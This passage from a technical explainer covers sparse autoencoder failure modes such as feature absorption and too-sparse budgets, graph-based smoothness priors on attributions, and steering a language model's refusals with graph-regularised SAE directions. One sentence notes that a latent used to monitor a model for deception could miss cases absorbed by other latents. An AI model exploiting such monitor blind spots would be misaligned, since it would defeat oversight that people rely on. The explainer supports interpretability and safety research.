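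They also found a less visible problem, which they named feature absorption. Suppose a parent feature p ("starts with S") is present whenever a child feature c (the word "short") is, and p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation for "short" is p + c. An SAE with a latent for each feature would set both latents to 1, so L0 and L1 would both be 2. It could instead point the child's latent along the unit vector (p + c)/√2 and set it to √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction would be the same, but L0 would fall to 1 and L1 to 1.41. The parent's latent would then be inactive on "short" but would still activate on other words that start with S.

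Absorption also lowers L0, so designs that prevent shrinkage do not prevent absorption. In a TopK SAE, absorption lets another latent take one of the k active places, which can reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty. In their proof, the child's decoder direction is p + c without normalization, which is longer than 1, so the L1 penalty on the child's input falls from 2 to 1.

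They confirmed this with an SAE that had four latents, trained on artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, the SAE learned them perfectly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature no longer activated when the rarer one was present. With decoder directions of length 1, absorption would reduce the average L1 for this pair from 0.30 to 0.27. The SAE had enough latents for all the features, so lack of capacity did not cause the absorption.

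The "short" example comes from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. One of its latents seemed to detect words starting with S, but on "short" another latent activated instead. This second latent's decoder direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before ablating it.

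Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They measured it only on first letters and probably underestimated its rate there, because they did not count cases where the parent's latent was weakly active or several latents shared the absorbed feature. Someone who used a single latent to monitor a model for deception, for example, could miss cases that a more specific latent had absorbed.

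### Too few active latents

An SAE can also learn the wrong features when it can use fewer latents per input than there are features present. Suppose two perpendicular features of length 1 occur together in 10% of inputs, exactly one of them occurs in another 30%, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. If its decoder directions match the two features, the squared error is 0 for inputs with one feature and 1 for inputs with both, or 0.10 on average. Tilting each direction by 17° towards the other raises the error on single features to 0.09 but lowers it on pairs to 0.44. The average falls to 0.07, so the wrong directions give a lower loss.

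Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on a larger scale. They generated activations from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with budgets of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with a budget of 11 learned the true features. With a budget of 18, some latents were mixtures of features but many were correct. With a budget of 5, every latent was a mixture, yet the SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than one built from the true features and limited to the same budget (4.88).

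Each latent mixed in a positive amount of the features that tended to occur with its own feature, and a negative amount of those that tended not to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. They also prove that when the budget is too small, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. Raising the budget from 2 to 11 during training did not fully repair the latents, but lowering it from 20 to 11 still produced the true features.

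This undermines the standard practice of plotting SAEs' reconstruction error against L0 and choosing the design with the lowest error at each L0. On the artificial data, a researcher who did this would reject the correct dictionary at L0 values below 11.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use an indirect measure, the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain the same features point in similar directions, which raises this average. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on more than 100 probing tasks in which each probe could use only a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly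 used SAEs are too sparse.

The evidence from language models is less clear than the evidence from artificial data. In one Gemma layer, the similarity measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are too low. There may be no single correct value, since an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. The best value may also depend on the task. In the earlier study of absorption, Gemma's first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though Chanin and colleagues warned against treating these ranges as optimal.

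### Nested losses

One response to absorption is to require part of the dictionary to work alone. In the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after Russian nesting dolls, the loss is a sum of reconstruction errors,

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² for m = m₁, m₂, …

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. Suppose that the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is not. If the parent's latent is inactive on "short", the smallest group reconstructs nothing of p + c and its error is 2. If the latent is active with a value of 1, the error is 1. Absorption therefore now has a cost.

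Bussmann and colleagues trained such SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents in nested groups, the smallest of which had 2,048. The table compares their results with BatchTopK's at an average of 40 active latents.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train but isolated concepts better. When the researchers ablated the latents for one class of text, classifiers for other classes lost less accuracy. Bussmann and colleagues argue that the slightly worse reconstruction is expected, because the nested loss discourages saving latents by absorbing features. This agrees with evidence from artificial data that the lowest error does not indicate the best features.

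But the nested loss may bring back mixing. Earlier work that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite found that SAEs with too few latents in total also mix correlated features, and the smallest group has to reconstruct every activation with only 2,048 latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that SAEs learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

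It is also possible to nest the budget instead of the dictionary. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, use the average

(1/K) Σ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖² for j = 1 to K

where x̂ⱼ uses only the j most active latents. With K = 128, a single SAE on Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for budgets of 32, 64 and 128. An ordinary TopK SAE trained for 128 latents did worse when the researchers cut its budget afterwards, and many more of its latents almost never activated. Calculating the error at only every eighth budget worked equally well.

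On an automated interpretability test, the nested SAE scored about the same with 128 active latents as with 32, while ordinary SAEs tended to score lower with more active latents. But Balagansky and colleagues' main evidence is a plot of reconstruction error against L0, the comparison that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found misleading. Every budget in the average is also below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of about 200 for the same language model. If that estimate is right, every term in the loss rewards mixing correlated features to some extent, which Balagansky and colleagues did not test for.

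### Description length

Another proposal is to replace the count with the length of a message. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a model's activations to a friend as SAE codes, together with the decoder that turns the codes back into activations. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so for a large dataset the codes make up nearly all of the message. For each active latent, the message has to state which latent it is and how large its value is. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits of precision per value, this takes about

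L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

A larger dictionary can lower L0, but each active latent then takes more bits to identify. For a public GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one latent for every possible 128-token text, so that L0 is always 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, but they appear to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE's 1,405. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE because it only approximates the activations, explaining 93% of their variance.

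Description length can also indicate when a combination of features should have its own latent. Suppose that features A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can use one latent for each, or it can use three that are never active together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option always has a lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. To state whether a latent with frequency q is active takes an average of

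H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

| Inputs with both A and B | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The extra latent makes the message shorter if A and B nearly always occur together, but slightly longer if they are independent. L0 does not distinguish between these cases.

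Minimizing description length does not by itself prevent absorption. Take the frequencies from Chanin and colleagues' experiment, 25% for the parent and 5% for the child. Without absorption, encoding the two latents independently takes H(0.25) + H(0.05) = 1.10 bits. With absorption, the parent's latent is active on only 20% of inputs and the total falls to 1.01 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this with a hierarchical code, which encodes the child only when the parent is present. This takes H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.2) = 0.99 bits, so keeping the parent active gives the shortest message by a small margin. An ordinary SAE treats its latents as a flat list, so it doesn't get this saving.

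In their one experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities on images of handwritten digits, and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. The latents of sparser SAEs looked like whole digits, and those of denser SAEs looked like small fragments. They used description length only to choose among trained SAEs, and suggest adding it to the training loss in future work. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't select an L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error.

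### Concepts that vary continuously

All of these methods assume a definite list of features to recover. But some concepts, such as temperature or the year, vary continuously, and a model may represent them along a curve. Sparsity then rewards dividing the curve into pieces. Suppose a model places colours around a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular axes describe every point on the circle, but latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs four, one for each end of each axis. A colour halfway between two axes needs two active latents with values of 0.71, for an L1 of 1.41. A single latent pointing directly at that colour needs a value of only 1. Giving each colour its own latent therefore lowers both L0 and L1, for the same reason that absorption does.

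In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say an SAE captures such a concept if a small, fixed group of latents represents all its values. They call it tiling if the SAE instead assigns different latents to different regions. In tests on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, helices and other shapes, capture was best when the SAE was allowed about four latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, many redundant latents were active at once.

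Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on Llama 3.1 8B with budgets of 64 to 256. All five spread each concept over many more latents than it had dimensions, in a mixture of capture and tiling. When the concept was calendar years, some latents followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. They suggest that this spreading accounts for some known problems with SAEs. Different training runs can divide the same curve in different ways, and changing one latent can push an activation off the curve.

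A researcher would therefore have to identify the group of latents that represents a concept before interpreting any of them. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of finding these groups, using three latents each for colours, days of the week and temperature. Two measures based on which latents were active together separated the three concepts, but similarity between decoder directions did not.

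## Smoothness over a graph of features

The smoothness term in the loan example linked only two features, card debt and car-loan debt. A model with thousands of inputs needs many such links, which researchers describe with a graph. Each feature is a node, and each link has a weight that sets how strongly the values of its two nodes should agree. For photographs, the links usually join neighbouring pixels, while a biologist might link genes that interact.

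### Squared and absolute differences

The Laplacian penalty adds up the squared differences across all the links, counting each link once:

Σ wᵢⱼ (φᵢ − φⱼ)²

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between nodes i and j. The name comes from the graph Laplacian, the matrix L = D − W, where W holds the link weights and D holds each node's degree, or the total weight of its links. In matrix form the same sum is φᵀLφ. Total variation uses absolute differences instead:

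Σ wᵢⱼ |φᵢ − φⱼ|

The table compares the two on a path of four nodes, where each node has a link of weight 1 to the next.

| Values along the path | Laplacian penalty | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1/3 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

A drop of a given size has the same total variation whether it happens in one step or in three equal steps. The Laplacian penalty is three times as high for the single step, because it squares the differences, so one large difference adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total.

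This affects the explanation once the loss also includes a fidelity error. Suppose the measured effects are (1, 1, 0, 0) and the loss is the squared error plus a smoothness penalty with a weight of 1. With the Laplacian penalty, the best attributions are (0.86, 0.71, 0.29, 0.14), which turn the drop into a slope. With total variation, they are (0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25), which shrink the drop but keep it in the right place. Total variation therefore suits photographs, where a pixel on the edge of an object may matter much more than its neighbour in the background. As a prior, total variation corresponds to a Laplace distribution over the differences, which makes occasional large differences more probable than the Gaussian that corresponds to the Laplacian's squared penalty.

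In the ordinary Laplacian penalty, a node with many links appears in many terms, so a few well-connected nodes can dominate the sum. The normalised Laplacian corrects for this by dividing each value by the square root of its node's degree:

Σ wᵢⱼ (φᵢ/√degᵢ − φⱼ/√degⱼ)²

This sum is zero when the values are proportional to the square roots of the nodes' degrees, not when they are equal. On the path, the two end nodes have degree 1 and the two inner nodes have degree 2, so the flat list (1, 1, 1, 1) now scores 0.17, while (1, 1.41, 1.41, 1) scores 0. In a larger graph, a node of degree 100 would need five times the value of a linked node of degree 4 for their term to be zero. The correction therefore favors larger values on well-connected nodes, whether or not the explained model relies more on those nodes.

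None of these penalties measures stability. A method that assigns 1 to every pixel of a photograph and 5 to every pixel of an almost identical photograph is unstable, even though both explanations are perfectly smooth. A method that credits only one pixel, the same one in both photographs, is stable, but its explanations are not smooth.

### Attributions that are cheap enough to train on

To train a model with an attribution prior, the algorithm has to recalculate the attributions at every step and follow their gradients, so they must be differentiable and quick to compute. Ross and colleagues, who trained the first model of this kind, penalised the model's gradient with respect to features that a person had marked as irrelevant. Erion and colleagues extended the idea to priors on relations between features, which don't require anyone to know in advance which features matter.

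They also replaced the gradient, because it can be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose an income of x adds min(x, 1) to a loan score, so the score stops rising once income reaches 1. For an applicant with an income of 3, the gradient is zero, yet reducing her income to 0 would lower the score by 1.

An older method, integrated gradients, avoids this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplying by the distance. Between 0 and 3 the slope is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The method Erion and colleagues introduced, expected gradients, also averages over many baselines drawn from the training data:

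φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

where x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. If half of all applicants have an income of 0 and half have an income of 2, the attribution is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. This equals the difference between the applicant's score of 1 and the average score of 0.5. In general, the attributions for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output, a property called completeness.

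Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, and one earlier attempt to train on it took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Training with expected gradients can work with a single random draw of x′ and α per input at each step. One draw gives a poor estimate, but Erion and colleagues argue that the errors average out over many training steps, as they do when a network trains on small batches of data.

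That argument is incomplete for smoothness penalties, which depend on the size of a difference. If the difference between two pixels' attributions is +1 in half of the draws and −1 in the other half, their true attributions are equal, but the average penalty is 1. So with few draws, the penalty also discourages attributions that vary from one draw to the next.

Erion and colleagues compared several methods for explaining trained models, including expected gradients, on 18 benchmarks that mask features in order of their attributions and record the effect on the model's output. On artificial data with correlated features, expected gradients scored best on 17 of the 18. It scored only slightly higher than integrated gradients, but both scored far higher than the plain gradient (3.73, 3.67 and 0.10 on a typical benchmark).

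### A gene network and drug response

The main test of the Laplacian penalty used a model that predicts how well drugs work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The model took a patient's gene activity and the identity of a drug as inputs, and predicted the concentration of the drug that kills half of the patient's tumour cells. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, and Erion and colleagues kept a fifth of the patients for testing. They took the graph from HumanBase, a public database of gene interactions in different tissues.

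The penalty applied to each gene's average absolute attribution across all samples. Linked genes therefore had to be about equally important overall, but they could push the prediction in opposite directions or matter for different patients.

The researchers trained an ordinary network, then added five epochs (passes through the data) that alternated between minimizing the prediction error and the graph penalty. This lowered the penalty by nearly two orders of magnitude, although smaller attributions overall could account for some of the reduction. The researchers repeated each procedure ten times and compared how much of the variation in drug response the networks explained in the test patients.

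| Procedure | Result compared with the ordinary network |
|---|---|
| Penalty with the HumanBase graph | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Penalty with a random graph that has as many links | No significant difference (p = 0.23) |
| HumanBase graph, with the penalty on gradients | No significant difference |
| Extra epochs without the penalty | No significant difference (p = 0.76) |

The network with the HumanBase graph also did better than a graph convolutional network, which builds the graph into its architecture. The graph helped a linear model too, so the benefit isn't specific to deep networks.

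One plausible reason is that linked genes often carry similar information. If the activity of two genes reflects the same process in the cell, and each is measured with independent noise, a network that averages the two has half the noise variance of a network that uses only one. Smoothing over a random graph would average unrelated genes, which wouldn't help.

The random-graph control has two weaknesses, however. The reported tests compare each network with the ordinary one, and a significant result in one test and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the two graphs differ in effect. Placing the links at random also changes how many links each gene has. If the real graph has a few highly connected genes, the random one loses them. The benefit could then come partly from knowing which genes are well connected, not only which genes interact. A random graph that kept each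 gene's number of links would separate these explanations.

### Smoother image classifiers

For images, Erion and colleagues penalised the total variation of the attributions over neighbouring pixels. A classifier could reduce this penalty without changing its decisions by scaling down all its raw class scores, which also scales down all its attributions. To prevent this, they divided each attribution map by its standard deviation before calculating the penalty.

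They chose the penalty weight that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the original. On CIFAR-10, this caused the fall in accuracy from 0.93 to 0.85. But the classifier was more robust. When they added strong random noise to the test images, it was more than twice as accurate as the original. A classifier trained with the same penalty on its gradients was less robust.

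Most of this advantage depended on accepting the loss of accuracy. With a stricter limit of 1%, accuracy on clean images was 0.925, and the penalties on expected gradients and on plain gradients each improved robustness only slightly. The two penalties also performed similarly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In a larger test on ImageNet photographs, fine-tuning a classifier with the penalty for one epoch lowered its accuracy from 70.9% to 69.9%. Another quarter of an epoch with twice the penalty weight lowered it to 67.4%.

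The noise test measures whether the classifier's answers stay correct, not smoothness or stability as defined here. A classifier could keep giving the right answer while the features it relies on change. But the result does show that training with the penalty changed the classifier's behavior as well as its attribution maps.

### The opposite penalty

Erion and colleagues also tested a prior that rewards unequal attributions, using the Gini coefficient. They describe it as similar to total variation, but normalised and with the opposite sign in the loss. In effect, every feature is linked to every other, and larger differences between their attributions lower the loss.

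They used it to predict whether people in an American health survey would still be alive ten years later. The survey had 13,000 participants and 35 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. To simulate having little data, they trained each network on 100 people, tuned it on another 100 and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples.

On average, the networks with the Gini prior ranked survivors above non-survivors more accurately than networks with an L1 penalty on their weights, and they were also sparser. Every comparison in the main experiment was statistically significant. The greater sparsity is partly expected, because the researchers measured it with the same Gini coefficient that the prior rewards, so accuracy is the more independent test.

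Both the attribution method and the penalty contributed to accuracy. The Gini prior was less accurate with plain gradients than with expected gradients. With expected gradients, an L1 penalty was less accurate than the Gini prior.

One prior improved predictions by spreading importance across related genes, and another improved them by concentrating importance on a few medical variables. Neither smooth nor sparse attributions are better in general. A penalty helps when it matches the structure of the data, and a researcher can check this only by testing the predictions on new cases.

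### Exact attributions from one gradient

The single random draw that makes expected gradients cheap also makes it inaccurate. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, found a way to calculate integrated gradients exactly from one gradient, provided that the network has no bias terms. A bias term is a constant that a layer adds to its result. Without these constants, and with common activation functions such as ReLU, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The slope is then the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input, so there is no need to average it. With a baseline of zero, the attribution is simply

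φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

For example, if f = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and the input is (3, 1), the output is 5 and the slopes are 2 and −1. The attributions are therefore 6 and −1, which add up to 5. Such a network can't produce the capped income score, because a cap at a fixed level requires a constant.

Hesse and colleagues call this method X-Gradient. Removing the bias terms from three image classifiers lowered their top-five accuracy on ImageNet by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. On one of the classifiers without bias terms, X-Gradient and integrated gradients both scored 7.38 on a benchmark similar to those above, but integrated gradients needed 128 gradient calculations. Expected gradients with one draw scored 5.41.

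Hesse and colleagues then repeated the ten-year survival experiment with the Gini prior. X-Gradient gave more accurate networks than any other method that used a single gradient. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws to match it and did slightly better with more. For a large image classifier, they estimate that training with 32 draws would take about 130 times as long as training with X-Gradient. These results support the view that better attributions make better priors, and cast doubt on whether a single draw is enough. But they didn't repeat the gene or pixel experiments, which tested smoothness, so the evidence covers only sparsity.

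X-Gradient's fixed baseline hides pixels with a value of zero. It also gives different attributions to neighbouring pixels that have the same slope but different brightness, which could be a particular drawback for smoothness. A smoothness penalty on X-Gradient would therefore depend on contrast in the image as well as on how the classifier treats the image. Expected gradients has a milder form of this problem, since it also multiplies each slope by a distance from a baseline.

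### Smoothing the directions of a sparse autoencoder

Yeon and colleagues applied the Laplacian penalty inside a language model. They argue that behaviours such as refusing a harmful request involve many neurons acting together, and that an ordinary SAE tends to split such a pattern across several weakly related latents. They expected that a penalty based on which neurons are active together would keep the pattern intact.

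Each node of their graph is a neuron, meaning one coordinate of the model's activations at a given layer. The researchers ran the model on harmful and harmless prompts and averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt. This gave each neuron a list of values, one per prompt. Two neurons are linked if the cosine similarity of their lists is at least 0.6, and that similarity is the link's weight.

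The SAE then minimises a loss with four terms:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₁ ‖z‖₁ + λ₂ · classification error + λ₃ Σ dⱼᵀ L dⱼ

Here h is the averaged activation, ĥ its reconstruction, z the sparse code, dⱼ the decoder direction of latent j and L the normalised Laplacian. The classification error is the error of a simple probe that predicts from z whether a prompt is harmful. Yeon and colleagues chose the normalised Laplacian because neurons with far more links than others would otherwise dominate the penalty.

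The last term compares neurons within one decoder direction, not one latent with another. On the four-node path, a direction of (0, 1, 0, 0) would have a higher penalty than a flatter one, but the other latents' directions would not affect that penalty. Yeon and colleagues criticise ordinary SAEs for treating latents as independent, yet their graph term doesn't link latents either. A penalty that linked them would need a graph whose nodes are latents.

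#### Shorter directions

Shortening a decoder direction can also lower its penalty. Halving its length cuts the graph term to a quarter, and the SAE can keep the same reconstruction by doubling the latent's values. Many SAE designs fix the length at 1, but Yeon and colleagues do not do this in their loss or pseudocode.

The L1 penalty limits the shrinkage, because it grows when the latent's values do. For a direction of length s, the two penalties together are

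λ₁ a/s + λ₃ E s²

where a is the latent's average value when the direction has length 1, and E is the direction's roughness, meaning its graph penalty at length 1. The sum is lowest when s³ = λ₁a / (2λ₃E), so rougher directions end up shorter. At that length the sum is proportional to the cube root of E. Halving the roughness then reduces the two penalties by only about a fifth, whereas at a fixed length it would halve the graph term. Without a constraint on length, the loss still rewards smoothness, but less than its formula suggests.

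However, the directions did become smoother. Yeon and colleagues report the penalty divided by the squared length, which doesn't change when a direction shrinks. At one middle layer, the median of this ratio fell from 0.185 in the ordinary SAE to 0.030. They also rescale every direction to length 1 before using it to steer the model.

#### Results for steering

Yeon and colleagues tested whether the directions could make a model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. They scored candidate directions from four layers of Llama 3 8B on smoothness, usefulness for predicting harm and measured effect on refusals, and selected about 5,200. A separate classifier then decided when to apply the selected directions. The main measure of success was the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused.

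To isolate the effect of the graph, they ran the same procedure with an SAE trained without the graph term. Adding the term raised the score on JailbreakBench, a public set of test requests, from 58.8 to 78.9. The model refused 84.6% of harmful requests, up from 67.8%, and 5.7% of harmless ones, down from 9.0%. The gains on two other sets of requests were 16.8 and 18.8 points. Accuracy on general knowledge and arithmetic was about the same with either SAE.

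The shared procedure is not entirely neutral, because it selects directions partly for smoothness, which only one of the two SAEs learned to produce. But smoothness seems to be related to usefulness. Among the graph-trained SAE's selected directions, the smoothness score had a correlation of 0.73 with the measured effect on refusals. These directions had already been selected partly for smoothness, so the correlation may not hold across the whole dictionary.

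The researchers also varied the graph, using the prompts on which they had tuned the method.

| Graph | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.6 | 90.1 |
| Each neuron's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity | 86.7 |
| Correlation | 84.7 |
| Covariance above a threshold | 82.8 |
| Random links | 60.1 |
| No graph | 53.6 |

All four graphs based on the neurons' activity did much better than random links. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the paper reports two different scores for an SAE without a graph. In another comparison on the tuning data, the full method again scores 90.1, but the SAE without the graph term scores 72.5. If 72.5 is the right baseline, the graph adds about 18 points instead of 36, and random links make the SAE worse.

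The label of the lowest row, "identity, no graph", may explain the discrepancy. If the researchers replaced the Laplacian with an identity matrix, the term would penalise the length of every direction, which is not the same as having no penalty. The smaller estimate also agrees better with the 20-point gain on JailbreakBench.

These experiments measure how well the directions change the model's behaviour. A direction can steer the model effectively even if the model doesn't normally use it to decide whether to refuse. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not establish how the model implements refusal. They describe the graph as a useful assumption for steering, not as the only correct one.

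### Credit for features the model ignores

The main objection to smoothness penalties is that they can credit features the model does not use. Suppose a model relies only on the second node of the four-node path, so the measured effects are (0, 1, 0, 0). With a squared error and a Laplacian penalty of weight 1, the best attributions are (0.24, 0.48, 0.19, 0.10). More than half of the credit has moved to features that have no effect on the output. Total variation with the same weight gives every node 0.25, so the attributions no longer show which feature the model uses.

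The gene experiment shows how smoothing attributions after training could mislead a researcher. Erion and colleagues point out that an ordinary network may rely on a single gene from each group of correlated genes. Smoothing that network's attributions would make the rest of the group seem important too, even though changing the activity of those other genes would not change the prediction.

An attribution prior addresses the objection by changing the network, as with the retrained loan model, so that it really does use the related genes. The improved predictions are evidence of such a change. In the ImageNet test, training penalised only expected gradients, but the attribution maps were also visibly clearer when Erion and colleagues drew them with integrated gradients or plain gradients. This suggests that the classifier itself treated neighbouring pixels more alike, though the comparison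 relies on judging example images by eye.

The answer does not apply to graph-regularised SAEs, because training them doesn't change the language model. The reconstruction error gives only limited protection, since it doesn't measure whether later layers use a neuron. The graph doesn't measure this either, because it records only which neurons are active together.

Even when the model does change, the attributions may reflect the graph more than the world. Suppose two genes always have the same activity. A network that uses only the first and a network that uses their average make identical predictions for every patient, so they fit the data equally well. The graph penalty is lower for the network that uses the average. An explanation that attributes the prediction to both genes is then accurate about that network, but it is not evidence that the second gene affects the disease.

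The same problem affects one result from the leukaemia experiment. Erion and colleagues checked whether each network's most important genes belonged to known biological pathways. They found about 155 significant pathways for the network with the graph prior, including several related to this leukaemia, and 2 for the ordinary network. They take this as a sign that the prior captures more of the relevant biology. But genes in the same pathway are likely to be linked in an interaction network, so a penalty that makes linked genes equally important should produce such groups anyway. The better predictions for new patients are stronger evidence, because the graph does not contain those patients' results.

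### Choosing the graph

The three graphs in these experiments came from different kinds of evidence. The pixel graph comes from the layout of an image, and using it assumes that neighbouring pixels should have similar effects, which is often false at the edge of an object. The gene graph came from a database that gives a probability for each interaction, and Erion and colleagues used a version that keeps only interactions with a probability above 0.1. The neuron graph came from the model being explained.

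A graph built from data still depends on the researcher's choices. Yeon and colleagues tried similarity thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which scored 65, 83 and 59 on a preliminary version of the score, and kept the one that worked best for steering. The choice of threshold therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of similarity measure. Graphs built from different samples of the training prompts had similar overall structure, so the graph doesn't just reflect which prompts were sampled. But all the samples came from the same collection, and prompts on other subjects might link different neurons.

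Link weights also can't be negative, so a link can only encourage similar values. Two neurons that always move in opposite directions are closely related, but their cosine similarity is negative, so they have no link. Erion and colleagues avoid this problem for genes by comparing the absolute values of attributions, which discards the direction of each effect.

When a model affects people, as the bank's does, choosing the links is partly a policy decision that cannot be made on predictive accuracy alone. Erion and colleagues suggest surveying experts in each field to decide which priors to use. Hesse and colleagues warn that people who choose a prior may build their own biases into it, and propose that an ethics committee review the priors in systems that affect the public.

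## Setting the weights: how the three terms conflict

A loss with both a sparsity penalty and a smoothness penalty needs a weight for each. The two weights interact, so a value that works well with one penalty alone may not work when both are used.

### Three features and two penalties

Suppose that ablating each of a model's three features changes its output by 4, 0 and 1, and that a graph links features 1 and 2. The loss is

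(φ₁ − 4)² + φ₂² + (φ₃ − 1)² + λ (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + |φ₃|) + γ (φ₁ − φ₂)²

| λ | γ | Best attributions | Squared error | Non-zero attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (4, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | (8/3, 4/3, 1) | 3.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | (3, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | (5/3, 1/3, 0) | 6.56 | 2 |

The smoothness penalty alone moves a third of feature 1's credit to feature 2, which has no effect on the output. The sparsity penalty alone removes feature 3, which does affect the output. With both penalties, the explanation has the right number of features but one of them is wrong, and the error is larger than the sum of the two separate errors.

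A researcher might expect the sparsity penalty to remove the false credit. However, smoothing only moves credit between the linked features, so the L1 size is 5 both before and after, and the penalty doesn't register the change. As long as both attributions are positive, the best values satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ = 4 − λ and φ₁ − φ₂ = 4/(1 + 2γ)

Thus λ controls the total credit of the pair and γ controls the gap between them. With γ = 1, feature 2 keeps some credit until λ reaches 2.67, but feature 3 loses all its credit once λ reaches 2, so no value of λ selects only features 1 and 3, the two that matter. Selecting only those two with both penalties in use requires γ < ½. For example, γ = ¼ and λ = 1.5 give (2.6, 0, 0.25), which selects the right features but understates the credit of both.

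The right λ also depends on the scale of the output. If the effects double to (8, 0, 2), the squared error and the smoothness penalty can grow fourfold while the L1 penalty only doubles. With λ = 2 and γ = 0, the best attributions are (7, 0, 1), so feature 3 keeps a nonzero attribution. A λ tuned on one model may therefore set too many or too few attributions to zero on another.

### Which conflicts are unavoidable

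An L1 penalty conflicts with fidelity by definition, because it shrinks every attribution that it doesn't set to zero. The other conflicts depend on the model. A limit of two features causes no error in this example, since only two features have an effect. A smoothness penalty would cause no error if the effects were (4, 4, 1), because the linked features would already have equal effects. Sparsity and smoothness conflict when a graph links a feature that the model uses to one that it doesn't.

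In their survey of explanation properties, Chen and colleagues call all such tensions "potential". They note that fidelity and simplicity conflict only when an explanation must leave something out, and describe a similar tension between fidelity and stability. The most stable explanation is the same for every input, which makes it useless. Researchers often make explanations more stable by averaging them over nearby inputs. The survey cites an experiment in which averaging reduced fidelity, but also a proof that it increases fidelity under certain assumptions.

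Another conflict arises only when a loss covers many people. A loss that averages the error over all applicants gives a small group little weight, so an explanation model can be faithful on average but much less faithful for that group. Equalising fidelity across groups may lower the average, and Chen and colleagues cite a proposal to instead maximise fidelity for the group where it is lowest.

### Penalties, budgets and trade-off curves

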